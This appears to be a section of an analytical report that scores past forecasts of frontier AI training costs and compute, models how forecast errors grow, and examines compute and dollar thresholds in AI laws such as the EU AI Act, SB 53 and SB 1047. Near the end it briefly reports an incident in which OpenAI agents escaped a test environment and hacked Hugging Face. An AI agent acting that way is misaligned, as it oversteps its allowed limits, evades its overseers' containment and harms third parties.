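A fair test compares a forecast with cost figures of the same kind. The main figures on record for final training runs at rental prices are about $80 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, $390 million for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and $490 million for Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI got the same Grok 4 figure from depreciation and electricity as from rental prices, so it can also serve as an amortised cost. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's amortised estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

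A developer may have trained a more expensive model without disclosing it. If such a run came to light, forecasts that now look too high would look more accurate, and those that were too low would look even less accurate. We can therefore be more confident that a forecast was too low than that one was too high.

### Forecasts of tenfold growth a year

In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), OpenAI measured how much compute well-known AI systems had used since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that popularised deep learning. The largest amounts had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI thought this could continue for several more years, but warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last.

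GPT-3 was already below the trend two years later. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated that the trend line had reached 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by GPT-3's release. That is 5.5 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Extended at the same rate, the trend line is about 80 times too high for GPT-4 and more than 900 times too high for Grok 4.

OpenAI's estimated rate of compute growth was probably too high from the start, because its series ended with the unusually large AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI put AlexNet at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times as much, which is half of what GPT-3 used two and a half years later. Meyer (2024) reports in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that by 2022, researchers with more data had found that compute had doubled only about every six months since the early 2010s, or grown fourfold a year.

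Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's trend to show that it could not continue. At constant prices, the largest training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. They expected growth to fall below the trend within two to three years, if it hadn't already. GPT-4, released 14 months after their paper, was far below the trend.

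They were right that the trend couldn't last, and the enormous error for 2026 comes from extending that trend. But a forecaster can know that a growth rate can't last without knowing which rate will replace it. A reader who took their report to mean that compute was about to level off would have been badly wrong, because GPT-4 used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Amodei's 2023 forecast also rises tenfold a year, from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure was fairly close. If OpenAI did most of GPT-4.5's training in 2024, the forecast was 2.6 times too high, and the uncertainty range for GPT-4.5's cost includes $1.2 billion. But a run that expensive is unlikely, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million of its 2024 budget on all its final training runs combined. The 2025 figure was 20 times too high.

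He gave similar figures in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten* quotes an interview in which he put current models at about $100 million, "plus or minus factor two or three", and models then in training at closer to $1 billion. He expected $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, 10 to 20 times the cost of Grok 4. On a podcast with Nicolai Tangen of Norges Bank, he said costs would reach $10 billion and $100 billion over "2025, 2026, maybe 2027", according to ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* The $100 billion forecast has a year left, but meeting it would take a training run 200 times as expensive as Grok 4's.

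The $10 billion figure looks much more accurate under a broader definition of cost. OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $8 billion in 2025. The 200,000 H100s that xAI had at Colossus that year would have cost about $8.6 billion to buy, assuming $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, and networking at 19% of the total. But measuring hardware purchases also raises the starting point, to $800 million for GPT-4. The cost of a cluster therefore grew about elevenfold in a little over two years, whereas Amodei's figures rise a hundredfold in two.

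Amodei was talking about the cost of training a model, and Cottier and colleagues read his figures as amortised costs. On that reading, $10 billion for one run in 2025 would have exceeded Anthropic's total compute spending that year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company's bill for computing and infrastructure was $433 million for the whole of 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had reached almost $10 billion in three months.

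The ladder was wrong mainly about timing. With two years per step instead of one, it would have predicted $1 billion for 2025, about twice what Grok 4 cost to train.

### Forecasts of slower growth

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2020 of when developers could afford the compute for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. She assumed that the most expensive training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) also gives her conservative figure of $300 million. Grok 4's $490 million falls between the two and is about half of her main forecast, or slightly less after adjusting for inflation.

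Her forecast growth rate was also close to later estimates. In 2020 she guessed that the largest unreleased run had cost $2 million to $8 million (quoted by Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar). Reaching $1 billion five years later would take growth of 2.6 to 3.5 times a year, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 in the later estimates.

The remaining error came from underestimating how much compute chips would deliver per dollar. In her 2020 model, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would pay for a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so her compute forecast was nearly right but her cost forecast was too high.

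After 2025, she expected spending to double only every two to two and a half years and eventually to level off at 1% of GDP. That growth is much slower than any rate fitted to past costs. It is too early to judge her forecast, but the lack of a new cost record since Grok 4 fits it better than continued growth of 2.4 times a year.

Two years after Cotra's report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions, to take part in a tournament on existential risks. Roughly 30 of them forecast the most that would be spent on compute for a single AI experiment by the end of 2024, and their median was $35 million. GPT-4 exceeded that less than five months after the tournament closed, even at its amortised cost of $40 million. If GPT-4.5 counts as a 2024 experiment, the median forecast was 11 times too low.

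The longer forecast did worse. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar infer from the superforecasters' answers that spending would double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. At that rate, the largest experiment of 2050 would cost about $300 million. xAI spent more than that on Grok 4 in 2025.

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Meyer in April 2024 that compute was still growing fourfold a year and costs were roughly tripling. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 gives a figure within 5% of the estimated compute for Grok 4. Meyer also reports that Epoch's median projection for the hardware cost of the most expensive model in 2030 was $140 billion, which Sevilla called "a naive extrapolation". To reach that figure by mid-2030, costs would have to rise from Grok 4's level by an average factor of 3.1 a year.

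Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which is less than four weeks away. Their trend gives $305 million for July 2025, and Grok 4, released that month, cost 1.6 times as much. No model is known to have cost more since then, while the trend has kept rising, so the forecast is now about twice the highest known cost. Even the low end of their interval for the growth rate, 2.0 times a year, gives $560 million, still more than Grok 4 cost.

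In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in 2024 to one million in 2026 and ten million in 2028. The first Colossus cluster matched the 2024 figure. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, 50% more than he forecast for 2026. The 2028 figure looks harder to reach, since Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of only 3.7 million by January of that year.

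Aschenbrenner's cluster forecast predicted construction well, but using it to predict the compute of the largest training run in 2026 would have given a figure many times larger than the known record.

### The scores

The table gives the estimated outcome for each forecast, or the highest known value so far if no outcome is final. The last column shows which part of the cost identity accounts for most of the error.

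| Forecast | Rule | Quantity | Predicted | Outcome | Error | Source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Doubling every 3.4 months | Compute of largest run, May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.5× too high | Training compute |
| The same | The same | March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 80× too high | Training compute |
| The same | The same | July 2025 | 4.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | 900× too high | Training compute |
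| Cotra, 2020 | Judgement of willingness to spend | Run cost, 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | 2× too high | Price-performance |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | OpenAI's trend at constant prices, as a warning | Run cost, June 2026 | over $20 trillion | $490 million | over 40,000× too high | Training compute |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Mostly current cost and a modest multiplier | Run cost, end of 2024 | $35 million | $390 million | 11× too low | Training compute |
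| Amodei, 2023 | Tenfold a year | Run cost, 2024 | $1 billion | $390 million | 2.6× too high | Training compute |
| The same | The same | Run cost, 2025 | $10 billion | $490 million | 20× too high | Training compute |
| Amodei, April 2024 | Roughly tenfold a year at first | Run cost, 2025–2026 | $5–10 billion | $490 million so far | 10–20× too high, nearly resolved | Training compute |
| Sevilla, April 2024 | Fourfold a year | Compute of largest run, July 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | under 5% | None |
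| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Tenfold every two years | Largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100s | 1.5 million | 1.5× too low | Number and speed of chips |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 2.4 times a year | Amortised run cost, start of 2027 | $1 billion | $490 million so far | 2× too high, unresolved | Training compute |
| Amodei, podcast | Tenfold steps | Run cost, by 2027 | $100 billion | $490 million so far | Unresolved | |
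| Epoch AI, 2024 | Past cost trend | Hardware cost, 2030 | $140 billion | | Unresolved | |

Most of the large errors come from forecasts of training compute, partly because compute grows much faster than price-performance, which leaves more room for error. Compute also depends on how much a few companies decide to spend, whereas price-performance is an average across a whole industry.

These forecasts are not a random sample, because people remember and quote striking numbers. A list of famous forecasts therefore probably makes forecasters look worse than they are, and an average of the errors would mean little.

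The same rule can also be accurate for one date and far off for another. Sevilla's rule of fourfold growth was almost exactly right for July 2025, but for December 2026 it gives seven times the compute of the largest known run.

### The case for simple trends

The forecasts with moderate growth rates did well over one to five years. Cotra's spending figure, Aschenbrenner's cluster size and the trend that Cottier and colleagues fitted have so far all been within about a factor of two of the known outcomes. That error is no larger than the uncertainty in the outcomes, since Epoch's range for GPT-4.5 spans a factor of nine.

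The superforecasters' estimate was too low by a factor of 11, which shows what can happen when forecasters trust a trend too little. In October 2022, anyone could have started from the common estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3 and assumed that costs would triple each year, as compute grew fourfold and chips got about 1.3 times better. That would have produced a forecast of about $700 million for the end of 2024, which was 1.8 times too high.

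However, a multiplier would have helped only forecasters who chose the right growth rate. Cottier's study from early 2023 found growth of only 1.6 times a year for large-scale systems. Starting from the same $4.6 million, that rate gives $40 million, almost the same as the superforecasters' answer.

A more detailed model doesn't remove this problem, because each added input is another forecast that can be wrong. In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of the FLOP a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, for three sensible reasons. Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100 she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of public rental prices, and utilisation had risen from a third to about half.

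Grok 4 got only about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At an unchanged budget of $1 billion, Cotra's revised input implies a run of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than seven times Grok 4's compute, whereas her original inputs had come within 20% of it. Two errors in the original inputs had partly cancelled, so revising one of them made the estimate less accurate. Cotra also lowered her odds of a $1 billion run by 2025, which moved the forecast back in the right direction.

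Other technologies offer more systematic evidence. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes an earlier comparison of several forecasting rules on historical costs. The two best rules, which performed about equally well, were a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall at a constant rate per year, and Wright's law, in which they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Experts with detailed knowledge don't always do better than simple rules. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were consistently too low by about a factor of three.

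### How an error in the rate compounds

If a forecaster assumes a yearly growth rate of g′ and the true rate is g, then after τ years the forecast is wrong by a factor of:

error = (g′ ÷ g)^τ

The two main estimates of cost growth, 2.4 and 3.5 times a year, lead to forecasts that differ by 46% after one year and by a factor of 6.6 after five. Starting from $40 million in March 2023, the cost would reach $1.3 billion by March 2027 at the lower rate, $6 billion at the higher rate, and $400 billion if it grew tenfold each year.

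An error in the starting value, by contrast, stays proportionally the same however far ahead the forecast goes. If GPT-4 cost $80 million instead of $40 million, every later forecast doubles. An error of this size matters more than the choice between rates of 2.4 and 3.5 for the first 22 months, and less after that. Forecasters should therefore focus mainly on estimating the current cost when predicting the cost of next year's model, and on the rate when looking five years ahead.

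Errors in dates behave differently. If a forecast of cost is wrong by a factor of k, and cost really grows g times a year, the date on which the cost reaches a given level is wrong by:

error in years = ln k ÷ ln g

A twofold error in cost moves the date when costs are forecast to reach a given level by about ten months if they grow 2.4-fold a year, and by less than four months if they grow tenfold. When growth is very fast, the starting assumptions can matter little. Lohn and Musser, for example, first held the price of computing constant and then let it halve every two years. This change delayed the date at which one run would cost more than US GDP by only 11 months, from June 2026 to May 2027.

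Changing the growth rate moves that date far more. According to Meyer, Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2022 study that found a six-month doubling time, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s. The six-month doubling time puts the date almost a decade later than OpenAI's faster rate does.

An error can also look different when expressed in years. Amodei's forecast of a $10 billion run in 2025 was 20 times too high. If costs started growing again in December 2026, from Grok 4's level and at 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, they would reach $10 billion between about May 2029 and May 2030, four to five years after his date. Whether that error is small or large depends on the decision the forecast is used for.

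### A model of forecast errors

The formula for compounding requires the true rate, which a forecaster doesn't know. Farmer and Lafond used past data alone to work out how large an error to expect. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

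log cost next year = log cost this year + average growth + noise

The noise is a random shock whose typical size, K, is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. With K = 0.3, a typical shock leaves costs about 35% above or 26% below where average growth would have put them. Each shock has a lasting effect because the next year's growth starts from the new cost. If costs instead followed a fixed trend line, an unusually expensive year would have no effect on the next.

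Suppose a forecaster estimates the average growth from the last m yearly changes and then forecasts τ years ahead. The error has two parts:

error = τ × (true growth − estimated growth) + sum of the shocks over τ years

The shocks partly cancel, so the expected square of their sum grows in proportion to τ. A mistake in the growth rate repeats every year, so its square grows with τ². A longer record makes the estimated rate more accurate and shrinks this part by a factor of m. Farmer and Lafond combine the two:

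expected squared error = K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The middle fraction corrects for estimating K from the same short record. The formula gives a finite answer only with at least four yearly changes.

The table applies the formula with K = 0.3, which is between Farmer and Lafond's estimates for transistors (0.24) and DRAM memory chips (0.38). Each entry is the factor by which a forecast is typically too high or too low. Cottier and colleagues' record covers about eight years.

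| Years ahead | Record of 5 years | Record of 8 years | Record of 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

Forecast error comes partly from chance, which no amount of data would remove, and partly from estimating the wrong growth rate. The two parts are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Chance causes most of the error over shorter horizons, while the wrong rate causes most of it over longer ones, such as a nine-year forecast based on five years of data on frontier models.

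Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by treating each past year as the present, estimating the growth rate from the previous five changes and forecasting the years that followed. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicts. They also found that unusual years tend to come in succession, which makes real errors somewhat larger than the simple formula implies.

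Errors for AI are likely to be larger. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with K rising roughly in line with the speed of improvement. If their fitted line applied to growth of 2.4 times a year, K would be about 0.7, and a five-year forecast from eight years of data would typically be off by a factor of 10 instead of 2.8. The nearest case in their data is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at a similar speed and whose K was 0.83.

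But Farmer and Lafond studied the cost of making a given thing, such as a watt of solar capacity. The closest match in AI is the price of an operation. The cost of a frontier training run also depends on how large a run the developer chooses to pay for, and a single board decision can change that. Farmer and Lafond also picked their 53 technologies by looking at the full records, which removed those whose trends had failed, and a forecaster can't know in advance which trends will fail.

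### Noise, a wrong rate or a new trend

A forecast can also fail because the true growth rate changes. Farmer and Lafond don't model such changes, although their historical data contain some. They found that the changes weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

The right correction depends on which of these problems a forecaster has. If the errors are noise, the forecaster should keep the same trend and widen the range around it. If the rate was wrong all along, it should be re-estimated from a longer or better-chosen record, as when researchers replaced OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time with six months. But if the trend has changed, older data make the forecast worse, and recent years should get more weight.

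The lack of a new cost record since July 2025 shows how hard it is to tell these apart. With Cottier and colleagues' growth rate, K = 0.3 and eight years of past data, costs should have grown 3.4-fold from Grok 4's level by December 2026. Under these assumptions, the chance of no growth is below 1%, which looks like strong evidence of a new trend.

The result is different when the forecast starts from GPT-4. The model predicts 26-fold growth in costs over the whole period, but the highest known cost grew 12-fold. Under the model, the chance of a shortfall at least that large is about one in six, so it could easily be noise.

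The second calculation is fairer because Grok 4 cost more than the trend predicted, and starting from a record high makes a later slowdown more likely to appear. Records also rise in steps, with flat stretches like the one between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, even when underlying spending grows smoothly.

Developers' statements are better evidence that something has changed. Anthropic, for example, says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

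If he is right, the link between capability and the size of a training run will keep weakening, and old data on run sizes will be a worse guide to what the best models cost. But Anthropic's figures cover only one company, and they don't rule out Anthropic or a competitor training a much more expensive model next year.

### Three projections for 2035

Over nine years, modest differences in the growth rate produce very large differences in the result. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much machine computing various energy supplies could support, projects frontier runs from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 to 2035 at three growth rates. The last column below converts the compute to dollars, assuming that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2026, as it did for Grok 4, and 1.49 times as much each year after that.

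| Growth per year | Basis | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.51 | Line fitted to twelve frontier models since 2012 | 10³¹·⁴ | $670 billion |
| 4.2 | Published estimate for the deep-learning era | 10³²·¹ | $3.4 trillion |
| 10 | Announced plans for data centres and chip production | 10³⁵·⁵ | $8,300 trillion |

The highest projection is about 12,000 times the lowest. The first two differ fivefold, even though both rates come from historical data. Sharma notes that the lower rate is sensitive to the choice of models. One of the twelve models, Google's BERT-Large, used unusually little compute, and leaving it out moves the rate towards 4.2. Including or excluding this one model from 2018 can therefore change the forecast for 2035 by a factor of up to five.

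The starting point also adds uncertainty. Sharma's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026 is a little below Grok 4's compute, while fivefold growth a year from GPT-4 would put the largest run of December 2026 at about 27 times Sharma's figure. The same 27-fold gap would remain in 2035.

Sharma presents the tenfold projection as a stress test. At the energy efficiency he assumes for 2026, 10¹² operations per joule, a run of 10³⁵·⁵ FLOP would take nearly 500 years of the world's current energy use. Even if developers put 100 to 1,000 times more energy into each run, chips would have to become at least a million times as efficient. That would bring them close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase one bit at room temperature.

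The slower projections are also doubtful because of cost. Even the lowest projection would require a single training run costing $670 billion, more than 1,300 times as much as Grok 4's. Cotra's spending ceiling of 1% of GDP would stop growth well before that unless price-performance improved much faster than it has so far.

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of about 3.5-fold in either direction for 14 years of data, a nine-year horizon and K = 0.3. The fivefold gap between the first two projections is only slightly larger, so the historical record is barely enough to distinguish them. Noise around the slowest trend could not plausibly produce the 12,000-fold gap to the third projection. For that, growth would have to speed up and stay that fast for nine years.

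## What the errors do to thresholds, reporting rules and risk forecasts

Lawmakers, regulators and safety researchers also plan around the size of future training runs, often using the same growth rates. If the rate is wrong, a law may cover far more or far fewer models than lawmakers intended, and a monitoring agreement may apply to the wrong data centres.

### When the largest run crosses a legal line

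A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on the developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and includes compute used for reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

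A constant growth rate gives the time until the largest run reaches a threshold:

t = ln(threshold ÷ current compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

The table starts from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. The growth rates are the long-run trend, the same trend with no further growth in training time, and the recent growth rate of the chip supply.

| Growth per year | Reaches 10²⁷ FLOP | Reaches 10²⁸ FLOP |
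| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | after 0.4 years (December 2025) | after 1.9 years (May 2027) |
| 3.6 | after 0.5 years (January 2026) | after 2.3 years (November 2027) |
| 2.5 | after 0.8 years (April 2026) | after 3.3 years (October 2028) |

All three dates for 10²⁷ FLOP have passed without a publicly known run of that size. If growth resumed now from Grok 4's level, the largest run would reach 10²⁸ FLOP between October 2028 and March 2030. A regulator preparing for models of that size therefore has to allow for any date from mid-2027 to early 2030.

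If Grok 4 used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, each date comes five months later at the fastest growth rate and nine months later at the slowest.

### How many models follow

The formula estimates only when the first model will cross a threshold, but a regulator's workload depends on how many models cross it afterward. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that number in three steps.

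They first projected the total compute used for AI. Their database implied growth by a factor of 6.3 a year, and a separate analysis of chip supply and use implied 3.4. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, which produced 4.1, and admitted that this weighting was subjective. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

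Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past data, the models in each tenfold size range together received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute as those in the range below. In 2023, for example, 90% of training compute went into models at least a tenth the size of Gemini Ultra, the largest.

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
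| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 (45–148) |

Many models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP before it had any legal effect. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were among the very few models above it. There were about 30 by April 2025, four months before the duties began to apply.

To match the median forecast, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP has to grow about 2.7-fold a year. At a steady rate, there would be about ten by now. Nobody outside the companies can properly check the number, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that outside counts could be too high.

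The number of models a law covers will differ from either count. Kumar and Manning note that the EU wouldn't regulate a model offered only in China, and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But companies that modify someone else's model could also have legal duties.

A threshold can instead be set relative to the largest training run to date. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of that run's compute, Kumar and Manning expect it to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35. The number stays fairly stable because the threshold rises as training runs grow.

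But to set a threshold relative to the largest training run, regulators would have to know that run's size. A single run of 10²⁸ FLOP would also raise the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would exempt Grok 4 and every smaller model without making any of them safer.

### Whether the line should rise or fall

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as a standard meant to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. According to IT之家, Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for models from large developers.

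They disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall because they want it to catch different models. A threshold meant to catch only the largest models has to rise with training compute, while one meant to catch every model with a certain level of capability has to fall as better methods reach that level with less compute. The table updates the October 2023 threshold of 10²⁶ to December 2026 under each aim.

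| Aim | Assumed yearly rate | Updated threshold (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch only the largest models | Compute grows 5 times | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| | Compute grows 2.5 times | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Catch a fixed level of capability | Efficiency improves 2 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| | Efficiency improves 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| | Efficiency improves 6 times | 3.9 × 10²³ |

After just over three years, the highest threshold is almost 40,000 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from the choice of aim, but even for a single aim, plausible growth rates change the threshold by a factor of 9 or 30. Anthropic's tenfold reduction fits an efficiency gain of a little over twofold a year, which is near the bottom of the published estimates.

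Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argued for the lower threshold on 4 December, IT之家 reports. He said better algorithms had made compute a poor guide to the pace of the frontier, so a 10²⁶ threshold on its own could miss capable models. He added that Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a 10²⁵ threshold might cover more of its models than of most other companies'. His argument is more credible because the present threshold favours efficient developers.

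His example was an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California's government said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold. However, SB 53 defines reportable incidents partly by the harm they cause, such as death or injury, so lowering the compute threshold alone might not have made the hack reportable.

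David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10²⁵ FLOP cutoff could burden smaller developers and help better-funded ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times more. His estimate seems too high, since Grok 4, the largest known run, used about 50 times the proposed threshold, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the threshold.

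His worry about small companies is better founded. At the rental prices discussed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs between $9 million and $45 million. If price-performance keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, the same run will cost about a seventh as much in five years, and many more companies will cross the threshold. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 would exempt most of them, but it would also exempt a small company whose model had become dangerous.

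### Thresholds in dollars

Some bills have tried to spare small developers with a cost test. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

Which models such a test covers depends on what counts as "cost." By the estimates discussed earlier, GPT-4 exceeds $100 million only if the figure includes research staff or the purchase price of the whole cluster.

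The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* avoided most of this ambiguity by requiring developers to use the average market price of cloud compute at the start of the work. Google would have had to price its compute at the same rate as its competitors, despite its cheaper chips. But the bill relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment, and utilisation could still determine whether a run crossed the $100 million threshold. At the H100 rents of October 2025, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost $157 million at 30% utilisation and $94 million at 50%, so only the less efficient developer would have been covered.

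As compute gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold allows more of it, even if the law doesn't change. At Grok 4's price of about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, $100 million buys 10²⁶ FLOP, so SB 1047's cost and compute thresholds would have coincided in 2025. At the usual growth in price-performance, $100 million would buy 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years later and 7.3 × 10²⁶ after five years. The bill's annual inflation adjustment would have raised these amounts slightly.

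A chip shortage raises prices, so a dollar threshold captures smaller training runs. At $11 an hour for a B200, $100 million buys only 2.2 to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 1047 would not have covered a run of that size, because it also required a model to pass 10²⁶ operations. Under a law with only a dollar test, the same training run could be covered during a shortage and exempt a year later.

Versions of New York's RAISE Act also used $100 million tests, and one of them counted a developer's total spending on compute to train frontier models. That total never falls, so cheaper chips can't bring a developer back below the threshold. It also depends on how many models the company has trained, which makes it a better measure of the company than of any one model.

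SB 53 replaced training cost with revenue. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments raised the revenue cutoff for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million. SB 1047 had also used a $100 million figure, but for the cost of a training run. Revenue is easier to audit, and chip prices don't affect it. But a revenue cutoff can miss a well-funded start-up that has trained a very large model and sold little.

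### Who can afford a frontier model

Cost forecasts also shape ideas about whom a government needs to regulate. Belfield notes that GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and considers another 10,000-fold jump possible by 2030. Such a training run would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and require tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 GW of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. No academic group, open-source project or start-up could raise that much, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies. He also proposes that the US and its allies could train frontier models together.

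Training compute would have to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year to get from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030. This is slower than the long-run trend but faster than the recent growth in chip supply. If price-performance keeps improving at its usual rate, the final run would cost about $27 billion at rental prices. That is far less than the investment Belfield describes, because the clusters would keep working after the run.

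Planners can also underestimate frontier training costs. Clancy and Naugle's study of AI and national power used compute growth of 1.35 times a year, based on the median notable model. Price-performance improves faster than that, so a government that budgeted at their rate would expect frontier training costs to fall by about 9% a year. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million, it would set aside $300 million for a run five years later. If compute grew fivefold each year instead, the run would cost about $210 billion.

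Even an accurate forecast of frontier costs isn't enough to predict who will be able to build a model with a particular dangerous capability. Suppose Grok 4 had that capability. If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year and chips improve at their usual rate, the cost of matching it falls from $490 million to under $10 million in 2.6 years, or by early 2028. The same drop takes 3.6 years if efficiency only doubles each year and 1.8 years if it improves sixfold. A rule aimed at the biggest companies covers such a capability well at first, but possibly not for long.

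However, matching an old model is much easier than building a leading one. At the three companies with known budgets, final training runs took 10% to 23% of spending on R&D compute. At those shares, a developer training a model that costs as much as Grok 4 needs an R&D compute budget of $2 billion to $5 billion. So even when final runs are cheap, competing at the frontier can be too expensive for all but a very few companies.

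Followers also depend on the leaders. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. If that is right, a trend in catch-up costs based on years of fast frontier progress would underestimate followers' costs once the leaders slowed down.

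### How fast risks arrive

Many risk forecasts rely on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker asked what happens to this trend if compute growth slows. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and developing better algorithms also requires compute. They show that if compute and the time horizon both grow steadily, their growth rates must be proportional. Using OpenAI's compute projections, they find that AI would manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies.

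A rougher calculation shows how the delay builds up. If compute growth falls from 5 to 2.5 times a year, its logarithm falls to 57% of the earlier value, and the time horizon takes twelve months to double instead of seven. Going from one-day tasks to one-month tasks takes 4.4 doublings, or 4.5 years at the slower pace instead of 2.6.

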